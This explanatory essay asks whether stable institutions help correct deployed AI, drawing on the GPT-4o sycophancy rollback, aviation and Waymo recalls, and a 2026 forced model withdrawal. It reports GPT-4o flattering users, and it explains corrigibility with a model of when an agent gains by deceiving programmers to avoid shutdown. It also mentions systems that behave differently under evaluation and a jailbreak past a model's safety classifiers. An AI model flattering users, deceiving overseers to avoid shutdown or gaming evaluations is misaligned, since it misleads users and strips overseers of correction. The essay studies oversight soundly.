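# Does institutional stability help or hinder the correction of deployed AI systems?

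## What does it mean to correct a deployed AI system, and what is institutional stability?

An AI system counts as deployed once people outside the laboratory that built it rely on it. Examples include a public chatbot, software that reads hospital scans, and a risk score that a judge sees before sentencing. Some faults show up only after deployment. Correcting a deployed system means deliberately changing it, or how people may use it, to remove a fault. Corrections range from adding a filter on the system's answers to ending the service.

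Three parties can make such changes, and developers have the widest choice. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, described most of the options in its April 2025 post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It can change how it trains a model, rewrite the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message), add guardrails against certain kinds of answer, or restore an earlier version. It can also close the service.

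Regulators and courts control how an AI system may be used and whether it is available, but rarely change the software itself. In a comparison of six oversight arrangements, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices that contain AI, can issue recalls, require new labelling and withdraw a device's authorisation. Users have the least influence. They can give a chatbot custom instructions, rate its answers, or stop using it. A custom instruction may fix the problem for the person who writes it, but not for other users.

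Correcting a fault in a deployed AI system takes six steps, which together form the correction chain. Someone has to detect the fault, report it to a party that can act, authorise a change, make the repair, distribute it to every copy in use, and verify that the fault has gone. Different people may be responsible for each step, and a failure at any one of them can leave the fault in place, as when an excellent repair is never installed.

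### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, fed their doubts and anger, and encouraged rash decisions, as OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is the usual name for this behaviour in language models.

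The sycophancy came from the update's training. To make an update, OpenAI takes a base model, fine-tunes it on examples of good answers, and then runs reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes reward agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

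OpenAI's tests before release did not catch this. The model did well on the company's fixed sets of test questions, and people seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the test results over their impression, which it later described as "the wrong call". The company's account does not name a person or committee behind the decision or mention any regulator.

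OpenAI's rollout of the GPT-4o update began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The company spent the next two days watching usage and feedback. Users were reporting that ChatGPT praised almost any idea and even supported delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), so the public did a good part of the detecting and reporting. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday 28 April it began a rollback, replacing the deployed version with an earlier one. This took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. On 29 April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that free users had the old version back and that paying users would follow. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what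 went wrong* reproduces his post.

Evidence for the last step, verification, is thin. On 2 May OpenAI confirmed that GPT-4o traffic was going to the earlier version and described that version's answers as more balanced, but neither of its posts included a measurement. OpenAI also wrote that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", so the restored version may well have had a milder form of the same fault.

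OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its launch checks. It said it would treat problems of personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (confident false statements) as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was proxy measures or testers' judgement. It also said it might let volunteers try some updates before release, and promised to announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. It named no outside body that would check any of this. Still, the second post gave far more detail than most companies offer about such a failure. Willison (2025), a software developer who had found the first post "relatively thin", compared the second to a good outage postmortem, the report that engineers write after a service goes down.

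The whole correction took about four days from the end of the rollout. That is fast, and the circumstances were favourable. OpenAI still had the old version, could switch everyone over because it ran the service itself, and apparently needed nobody's permission. Users had also had the new version for less than a week. When OpenAI later withdrew GPT-4o altogether, many users objected.

### Three things that can be stable

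We can't say whether OpenAI managed this because its arrangements were stable or because they were loose until we specify which arrangements we mean. Institutional stability is the persistence over time of the bodies, rules, roles and expectations that govern a system, and some of these can change while others persist.

In *Institutions and the Performance of Economies Over Time*, the economic historian Douglass North (2005) distinguishes institutions from organisations. Institutions are the rules of the game: formal rules, informal norms and the way people enforce them. Organisations are the players, including firms, legislatures and regulatory bodies. A regulator and its rules can therefore each outlast the other. The deployed AI system is a third element, which its developer may leave alone for years or change every few weeks.

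The FDA is a long-standing overseer whose rules have changed. It has decades of experience with medical devices, and by early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 that use AI or machine learning, according to Rost. For devices that evolve after deployment, the agency has added the predetermined change control plan. The maker sets out in advance which changes it may make without a new approval and how it will test them, and the agency approves the plan.

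COMPAS is a commercial statistical tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court corrected how the tool was used without requiring any change to its software. The court could not verify the tool's method, which its maker kept as a trade secret. It let judges keep consulting COMPAS, but required written warnings about the tool's limits and barred judges from making the score the deciding factor in a sentence.

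GPT-4o kept changing while OpenAI's rule against sycophancy stayed the same. OpenAI released five major updates to the model in ChatGPT within about a year. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy throughout the April episode, when the model broke that rule and then returned to following it. The rule did little good before launch because OpenAI had no test for it.

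A person who praises the steady oversight of medical devices may not disagree with one who complains that courts cannot get rid of an old scoring tool, because the first is talking about a stable overseer and the second about a stable system.

### Corrigible models, and institutions that can correct them

In AI research, "corrigible" describes the AI system. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. They wanted such a system to tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or switch it off. It should not manipulate or deceive its programmers. If a safety measure breaks, the system should repair it or at least tell the programmers. It should also preserve their ability to correct it, including in any new systems it builds.

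Their worry was about incentives. An agent that maximises some goal will usually achieve more of it by continuing to run, so by default it has a reason to avoid shutdown. A small model makes this precise. The agent acts, the programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. If they leave it alone, the agent's score comes from its ordinary task. If they press, it gets a fixed score $c$ for shutting down. Now give the agent a way to make a press less likely, for instance by misleading the programmers. This costs it $\chi$ in task value, leaving $v$, and raises the chance of no press from $p$ to $p + \delta$. Misleading them gives the higher expected score whenever

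$$\delta (v - c) > p\chi.$$

Suppose that honest work is worth 10 and the chance that the button is pressed is one half. Deception lowers the value of the work by 1 and raises the chance of carrying on from 0.5 to 0.9. Then $v = 9$ and $\delta = 0.4$, and deception gives the higher expected score for any $c$ below 7.75. Making $c$ very large creates a different problem, because an agent that scores more for shutting down than for working has a reason to get someone to press the button, if necessary by doing harm. Setting $c$ equal to the best possible score from the task removes both incentives in this simple case. But Soares and colleagues knew of no solution that met all their requirements, which also covered any agents the system might create.

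The problem is still debated. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a method meant to work for any goal, whereas the off-switch game, a well-known 2017 result, holds only for an agent already trying to serve a human's interests. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) narrows the task to particular circumstances. It also drops the requirement that an agent never cause its own shutdown, since encouraging shutdown may be desirable when the agent's actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

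Soares and colleagues contrasted all this with the systems of their own day, which programmers could simply stop and modify when they found a bug. They were right about the engineering, but they assumed a programmer who knows about the bug, has the authority to act, and wants to.

Rost applies the word "corrigible" to governance to cover this missing part. An arrangement is corrigible if it has effective mechanisms, with enough authority, to correct, constrain or halt the AI system. A model may not resist correction at all while the institution around it is weak. COMPAS, for example, cannot resist anyone and is technically easy to retrain or replace. Rost, a single analyst, judges that the capacity to correct such tools is adequate but limited by governance, because no single authority has jurisdiction over all the places that use them. GPT-4o did not resist its rollback either, and the weak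 point was OpenAI's launch decision.

The model itself can also make correction difficult. Rost points to recent systems that detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. Even a regulator with full legal powers would struggle to correct a fault that disappears during inspection.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Concern about correcting technology is older than concern about AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge observed that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know about them and are able to change the technology. Early on they lack the knowledge, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", a passage that Croy (1996) examines closely in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. Collingridge's example was the car, whose design was easy to change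 in 1908, when nobody could foresee what it would do to the air. Today its harms are obvious, but it is hard to change. Much of the difficulty comes from entrenchment, in which other technologies come to depend on the car, so changing it means changing them too.

Collingridge thought that better forecasting could not solve this. He advised people to prefer decisions they can correct, where a mistake is quick and cheap to detect, does little damage in the meantime, and costs little to undo. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, a 2018 review of his work by Genus and Stirling, draws out some of his practical advice. When nobody knows what a remedy would cost, he recommended options with low fixed costs, so that less money is lost if the choice proves wrong. He also favored systems of many small units, which leave more options open than systems with a few very large ones, and advised continuing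 to monitor a technology after it has become entrenched. Collingridge acknowledged that flexibility has drawbacks, often the loss of economies of scale.

Croy objects that this cost can't be estimated in advance. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could work out the cost of monitoring it either, so a developer has no way to decide how much corrigibility to pay for. Croy adds that the mistakes might turn out to be trivial, or the problem might be so urgent that a less flexible solution is justified. Croy makes the more modest recommendation that some of the alternatives under development should always be corrigible.

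The objection seems right for choices as large as the car. It is weaker for a single software update, because the developer can roughly estimate the cost of keeping the previous version ready and may hear complaints within days. But it is stronger again for the product as a whole. In its second post on the April episode, OpenAI said that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. A company that did not foresee that use could hardly have estimated how much correcting the product would later harm the people who relied on it.

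### Two opposed claims

Collingridge argues that correction gets harder over time. North's work supports both that view and its opposite. North (1990) argues in *Stability and institutional change* that a stable framework makes complex exchange possible across time and distance, and the correction chain involves a good deal of complex exchange. A user who finds a fault needs someone to report it to. A regulator needs powers that developers expect to last, and a hospital that installs a repair needs to know that somebody competent has tested it. One claim is therefore that stability helps correction, because people can find and fix faults faster when responsibilities, powers and procedures are already in place.

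North also described what keeps a framework stable. Formal rules sit in a hierarchy, each level harder to change than the one before, and informal customs survive because they have become habits. Organisations develop under the existing rules and often depend on them to survive. The opposing claim is that stability hinders correction, because developers, regulators and users who have built their contracts, routines and income around a system have reasons to keep it as it is, faults included. On this view, the longer they keep it, the harder it becomes for them to change.

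## How can settled oversight make correction easier?

The argument that stability helps correction depends on the overseer and the rules being stable, however often the AI system changes. Oversight is settled in this sense when the overseer keeps its powers, staff and procedures from one year to the next.

### Power, records, reports and promises

Legal power matters most when the owner of a system does not want to change it. A regulator that lacks this power must ask a legislature for it, perhaps for years, while the fault stays in place. The US Federal Aviation Administration already has such power. GPO, the US government's publishing office, cites a statute that lets the agency's head reinspect any civil aircraft, engine or propeller at any time. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time), has no comparable power.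 Rost points out that it cannot compel a developer to disclose anything, require a change before release, or block a release that it thinks unsafe. Rost also notes that a regulator with legal power can order a shutdown without understanding how the system works inside.

Shared records and experienced reviewers make faults easier to detect. A hospital that gets one strange result from a scan-reading program can't easily tell whether the program is at fault. The FDA can compare that result with others, because it keeps a public database of adverse events (MAUDE) and employs reviewers who have assessed similar devices. Courts have nothing like this for sentencing tools such as COMPAS. Rost found no body that monitors these tools across US states, no standard way to report an error, and no sharing of performance data.

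People also have to be willing to report. In 1975 the FAA invited pilots and air traffic controllers to report dangerous situations, including ones they had caused. Many were wary of confessing to an agency that could suspend their licences. The next year NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names, and the FAA's own rules bar it from using the reports for enforcement except in cases of accidents or crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days will normally escape a penalty. Pilots have more reason to believe this promise now than in 1976, because the FAA has kept it for decades.

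Economists call such a promise a credible commitment. People believe it because its maker would find it hard to break. The best-known account is Douglass North and Barry Weingast's *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). England's Stuart kings often failed to repay loans on the agreed terms, so lenders were reluctant to lend to them. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown could no longer change the terms without Parliament. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and interest rates later fell a long way. North and Weingast argue that the Crown could borrow more because it had less freedom to default. Historians dispute how much the new constitution contributed. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found in 2006 that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for decades after the revolution, so lenders may have taken a long time to believe the promise.

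The same reasoning applies to a company deciding whether to monitor its products for faults. Suppose that monitoring costs $K$ to set up and then saves the company $b$ a year in penalties and delays, but only while the rule that requires it remains in force. If the rule has a probability $q$ of surviving from each year to the next, the expected saving is

$$b + bq + bq^2 + \dots = \frac{b}{1-q}.$$

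Suppose monitoring costs $K = 3$ to set up and saves the company $b = 1$ in each year the rule is in force. If the rule has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each year, the expected saving is 10, which exceeds the setup cost, so the company should set up the monitoring. If the chance is only 50 per cent, the expected saving is 2, and the company should wait.

Rost notes that the technical standards for the EU's AI Act have been late more than once and that legislators have deferred key obligations, with final deadlines now in late 2027. A company that prepared for the original dates spent money on compliance sooner than it had to, and may be slower to prepare next time.

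### From fault report to mandatory repair

Civil aviation has the most fully developed version of such a system. Its main instrument is the airworthiness directive, which eCFR's *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives* defines as a legally enforceable rule for aircraft, engines, propellers and appliances. A directive covers the whole correction chain, and the law assigns responsibility for each step before any fault appears. When Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models, was withdrawn in June 2026, there was no such sequence to follow.

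The process usually starts with the company that holds the type certificate, the FAA's approval of a design. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*, a guide for makers and owners, this company must notify the agency when it learns of any failure, malfunction or defect in something it made. An FAA safety engineer then prepares a worksheet. The FAA issues a directive if it finds that a product has an unsafe condition and that the same condition is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same design. The second requirement separates design faults from problems limited to one aircraft, such as poor maintenance.

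The maker has to develop the design change, while the FAA decides how quickly to act. The FAA's *Types of Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* lists three routes. Normally the agency publishes a proposed solution, invites public comments, and then issues a final rule that answers the substantive ones. If the danger is too urgent for that, it can issue the final rule first and take comments afterwards. The fastest option is an emergency directive, which the FAA sends directly to the aircraft's owners and operators.

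According to FAA's *Airworthiness Directive (AD)*, a directive describes the unsafe condition, lists the affected products, and gives the required corrective action or operating limits. Once a directive is in force, anyone who operates an affected aircraft without complying is breaking the law. This makes it much easier to get a correction into use than it is for a software company, since many of its customers may never install a security fix. The manufacturer must also include the correction in aircraft it builds later.

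Verification relies on paperwork as well as inspection. Owners must record which directives apply to each aircraft and how they complied. They may propose a different method of compliance to the FAA if they think it would be equally safe.

An obvious weakness of this arrangement is that the FAA depends on the maker to be competent and candid, because the maker reports many of the faults and designs nearly all the repairs.

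### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX, a model that had entered service in 2017, crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The plane was flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air. One of its two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was giving a false reading. A program called MCAS relied on that sensor alone and repeatedly moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. The pilots, whose manuals did not describe MCAS, eventually lost control.

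Nine days later, on 7 November, the FAA issued an emergency directive that gave operators three days to add a procedure to the flight manual. If the aircraft kept pushing its nose down, the pilots were to switch off the electric motors that moved the tail surface. The directive did not name MCAS or require any change to the software. The FAA meant it as an interim measure while Boeing worked on a redesign.

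In December 2018 FAA analysts estimated that the MAX would suffer about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody corrected the fault. (The US House transportation committee made the estimate public a year later.) The FAA let the aircraft keep flying. Fifteen crashes over several decades imply a small risk in any one month, and the agency thought the new procedure had made it smaller. But whether it had depended on what pilots would do with several alarms going off at once. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, later found that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced those alarms.

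On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people. The pilots had switched off the electric motors, as the directive prescribed, but the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel that moves the tail surface. China grounded the MAX on 11 March, and the European Union did so on 12 March. The FAA followed on 13 March, later than most other major regulators.

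The aircraft stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months. This time the FAA followed its ordinary process. It published a proposal in August 2020, allowed 45 days for comments, and issued a final directive in November. The new software compared both sensors, and MCAS could push the nose down only once for each high reading, with less force than the pilots could apply against it. The directive also required new manual pages, rerouted wiring, a test of the sensors and a flight without passengers for each aircraft. Pilots had to train in a simulator. Stephen Dickson, the head of the FAA and a former airline pilot, flew the aircraft himself before he approved it. European regulators did their own review and waited until January 2021 to let it fly again.

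The settled regime gave the FAA tools that nobody could have improvised in November 2018, including a legal power it could use within days, a way to reach every operator, and analysts with an established method for estimating risk. Later, the FAA could also keep the aircraft grounded until Boeing had satisfied it. Yet between the two crashes the FAA chose the weaker remedy, even though it had an alarming estimate of the risk and the power to ground the fleet.

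Part of the explanation is delegated certification, in which the FAA authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to check parts of a new aircraft's design on its behalf while the manufacturer continues to pay them. A serious reason for this decades-old practice is that the people who know most about a new design usually work for the company that made it. Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told the Senate in March 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do the work itself.

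Delegation left the FAA without some of the knowledge it needed after the first MAX crash. According to the House committee's final report (2020), Boeing employees discussed in 2013 not describing MCAS to outsiders as a new function, because this might lead to more certification work and pilot training. One of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA agreed with the plan. Boeing later made MCAS much more powerful at low speeds. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's certification engineers did not have the full details of MCAS until after the Lion Air crash.

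Boeing also discovered a smaller fault in 2017. A cockpit alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the MAX fleet. Boeing planned to fix the alert in 2020 and did not tell the FAA or the airlines about it until after the first crash. The reporting route existed and everyone involved knew about it, but the company decided the fault could wait.

It's hard to know whether the FAA would have grounded the aircraft in 2018 if it had studied MCAS itself, but it would have started its analysis from a better position. In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf, and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. An older regime can evidently correct its own rules, though this one did so only after 346 people had died.

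### A recall of driverless-car software

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, can distribute a repair much more easily because it owns its cars and updates their software itself. In August 2025 it released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature to keep them out of the way of buses. With the new software, a car that had stopped for a school bus was sometimes classified as an obstruction and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

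Waymo described a recall to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The first known event occurred on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October a company committee approved a repair outside the normal release schedule, and Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions.

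A television station in Atlanta broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus in September, and Michigan Public (2025) reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened its investigation in response to a media report. The school district in Austin, Texas, sent the agency a letter documenting 19 violations. NHTSA opened the investigation on 17 October, around the time Waymo's engineers were finding the cause, so it isn't clear whether federal pressure sped up the repair.

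The recall did not prompt the repair. Waymo's safety board decided to issue it on 2 December, two weeks after the last car had received the new software. But the recall made the repair easier to verify, because Waymo told a regulator in writing what the fault was, which cars had it, and when it had repaired them. Anyone who then saw a Waymo car pass a school bus could check whether it happened after the repair.

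By mid-January 2026, the Austin school district had counted 24 violations by Waymo vehicles passing school buses, some of them after the repair, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. One on 12 January had a different cause. The car stopped correctly and queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus. A change to the car's software could hardly have prevented the assistant's mistake.

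The district wanted a stronger remedy and had asked Waymo to stop operating around schools while children were arriving and leaving, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It asked again in January. Waymo's chief safety officer said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers did. If that holds around schools, removing the cars might put children at greater risk from the human-driven cars that replaced them. But the comparison is Waymo's own, and an average over all streets is weak evidence of how safely its cars behave around school buses.

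In November 2026 NHTSA opened a second inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, to find out whether the repair had worked. Most of the incidents it was examining happened after Waymo reported the repair complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. So NHTSA's standing procedure led to an official check on the repair, but about a year after Waymo installed it.

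California acted faster over a different fault. Waymo cars had driven into freeway construction zones in April and May 2026. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that it restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 cars, updated their software between 16 and 29 June, and began returning to freeways on 25 June. On 5 November three more cars entered a construction zone. Six days later California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo then halted freeway service nationwide, and on 19 November it filed another recall concerning closed freeway lanes, with the final repair still in development.

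Both agencies had settled powers but used them differently. After the December recall, Waymo could keep operating its cars near schools while NHTSA assessed whether the repair was adequate. In California, Waymo has to produce the evidence before it returns to the freeway, much as Boeing had to before the MAX carried passengers again.

### Rost's comparison of six arrangements

Aviation and road vehicles are only two fields, and their regulators are unusually powerful. Rost's April 2026 study covers a wider range. It rates six arrangements on corrigibility, with an emphasis on what outside bodies can do, and on institutional resilience, which means having backups and being able to keep working under stress. The possible ratings are strong, adequate, strained and failing.

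| Arrangement | Corrigibility | Institutional resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Sentencing tools in US state courts | Adequate | Adequate |
| FDA regulation of AI medical devices | Strong | Strained |
| EU AI Act | Adequate | Adequate |
| Nuclear safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Strained | Adequate |
| UK AI Security Institute | Failing | Strained |
| Frontier developers' voluntary commitments | Strained | Failing |

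Only the FDA is rated "strong" for correction, because of its recall powers and predetermined change control plans. Its resilience is weaker. Rost cites staff cuts of about 15 per cent while the number of devices is growing, and says that monitoring after approval is less thorough than the review before it. The FDA could therefore keep all its legal powers and still become slower to notice faults.

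Nuclear safeguards show that an overseer can last for decades and detect a fault, yet still be unable to get anyone to correct it. IAEA inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The regime survived North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and it improved its methods after missing a secret programme in Iraq. But any country may leave the treaty on 90 days' notice, and serious penalties depend on the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto. Inspectors identified violations by Iran years before the agency's board formally found the country in breach in June 2025.

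These ratings are limited evidence, because Rost did all of them alone and six cases are too few to establish a cause. The IAEA doesn't regulate AI and is included because people often propose it as a model for doing so. Some ratings could easily have gone the other way. Rost concedes that another analyst might reasonably mark the voluntary commitments as failing on correction, since no outside body can compel a developer to withdraw a model. Rost scored them above the UK institute because developers can correct their own systems, which seems generous for a question about outside authority.

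Resilience also differs from stability. A regulator might keep the same rules and staff for 30 years because nothing has ever strained it, then collapse in its first crisis, while another might survive many crises by changing its methods each time. Rost's ordering of the cases, elsewhere in the study, is more relevant to the value of stability. Rost ranks them by how far the AI's capabilities exceed the overseer's and finds that problems generally increase as that gap widens. But ordering the cases from the oldest institution to the youngest would fit about as well, since the FDA dates from 1906 and the voluntary commitments from 2023. That could be because experience helps regulators correct faults, or because governments happened to regulate the simpler technologies first.

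### What unsettled oversight has cost so far

The UK and US governments have both changed their AI institutes since founding them, which gives some evidence of what happens when an overseer is unstable. British ministers set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 without legislation. In February 2025 they renamed it the AI Security Institute, focused it on security, and dropped bias and discrimination from its remit. People who find those faults in a frontier model can no longer turn to the institute for help. Rost counts two changes of mandate in 15 months.

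There is less evidence of the broader loss of capacity that critics feared. After its name changed, the institute kept publishing evaluations, including a large report on trends in frontier AI. Inspect, its free software for testing models, is still available to outside researchers. The institute still depends on developers for access, as it did under its old name. By early 2026, Parliament had not passed the proposed bill to make evaluation mandatory.

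The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, after months of speculation that the government would close it, and its testing work continued. That July its staff found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. An attacker could have combined them with another weakness to take control of a user's session. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it had fixed the flaws within one business day of learning of them. The centre's name and priorities had changed, but its engineers still had a working relationship with OpenAI's, and this seems to have been enough to get the flaws fixed quickly. However, Rost reports that the United States withdrew from joint testing commitments with other countries and that the network of national institutes has weakened as a result.

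The loss of legal duties is easier to document. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety test results. The department proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024 but never finished it. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later issued a second order directing agencies to review their actions under Biden's order. A company that had put off preparing for the reporting rule would have avoided unnecessary work.

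The ChatGPT Agent case suggests that developers continued at least some information sharing with the government by choice, although many people had expected them to stop. California has since restored part of the duty to share information through SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of frontier models to report serious safety incidents. Rost notes that the law gives the state no authority over deployment.

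The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list came close to a more sudden failure. The list gives each publicly known software vulnerability a number, so that the researcher who finds a flaw, the company that repairs it and the customer who installs the repair all know they mean the same one. MITRE, a non-profit organisation, runs the list with US government money. In a letter leaked on 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that its contract would expire the next day, and security specialists feared that repairs everywhere would slow down. The government extended the contract within hours, and the service did not stop.

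In response to the scare, members of the CVE board announced a foundation meant to free the list from dependence on a single government. The EU launched its own vulnerability database in May, after working on it for some time. Alternatives make a complete collapse less likely, but competing numbering systems could bring back the confusion that the CVE list was created to end. The extension ran for only 11 months, to March 2026, so it postponed the question of who should pay.

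The US National Vulnerability Database, a related service, adds details to entries from the CVE list, such as how severe each flaw is and which products have it. In February 2024 this work slowed abruptly. The agency that runs the database blamed a growing number of vulnerabilities and a change in support from other agencies. By May, according to the security company VulnCheck, more than nine in ten of the vulnerabilities added since the slowdown were still waiting for analysis. A company that relied on the database to decide which repairs to install first would often have found a number and a short description but no severity score.

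## What happened when a model was withdrawn without an established procedure?

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX under a law Congress had written for unsafe aircraft. When the US government wanted Anthropic to withdraw an AI model in June 2026, it had no equivalent law, so the Commerce Department used one meant for exports. Japan Today reported that this was the first time a government had banned an advanced model made by a domestic developer.

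### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, and only selected partners could use it, for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block requests that look dangerous. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests.

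According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had helped test these safeguards before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a way past the safeguards that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. Anthropic had said at launch that narrower jailbreaks were probably unavoidable.

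Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way past some of the safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). According to a single unnamed source who spoke to Axios, officials contacted Anthropic at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw both models or face licensing restrictions (cited in Demir, 2026). The source also said that the officials gave no details of the threat and that the government had earlier approved Fable 5's release. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said instead that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused.

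The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. It barred foreign nationals in any country, including Anthropic's employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both within hours. Its other models stayed available.

### An export licence as a recall order

Commerce had sent an "is informed" letter, which confidentially notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect at once, with no public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The letters suit that purpose because the danger in those sales depends on who the buyer is.

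The reported danger of Fable 5 was what it might do for anyone who got past its safeguards, and an American could get past them as easily as a foreigner. Read literally, the letter let Americans keep using the model, and it led to a complete withdrawal only because Anthropic couldn't tell American users from foreign ones. The ban on foreign employees could also have hindered the repair. Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such controls might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

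Whether the letter was lawful depends largely on whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Under the export regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that ordinary use of Fable 5 releases neither. A user sends text and gets text back without seeing the source code or the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The Commerce Department itself explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

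Commerce still had an arguable case, and Rozenshtein called its authority plausible. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so a model's answer about attack software might qualify. Foreign laboratories can also copy some of a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers to huge numbers of questions, a process called distillation. Commerce could therefore argue that access to a model amounts to release. The *Harvard Law Review* essay replies that the regulations exempt finished programs from the rule on foreigners inside the country, even though engineers can, with effort, reconstruct source code from them.

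The letter's terms are harder to defend, because it cited a rule on military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but covered all foreign nationals. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government, arguing that no statute authorised the directive.

### The voluntary review

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for examining frontier models. Developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they released it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. One clause ruled out reading this part of the order as authorizing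 mandatory licensing.

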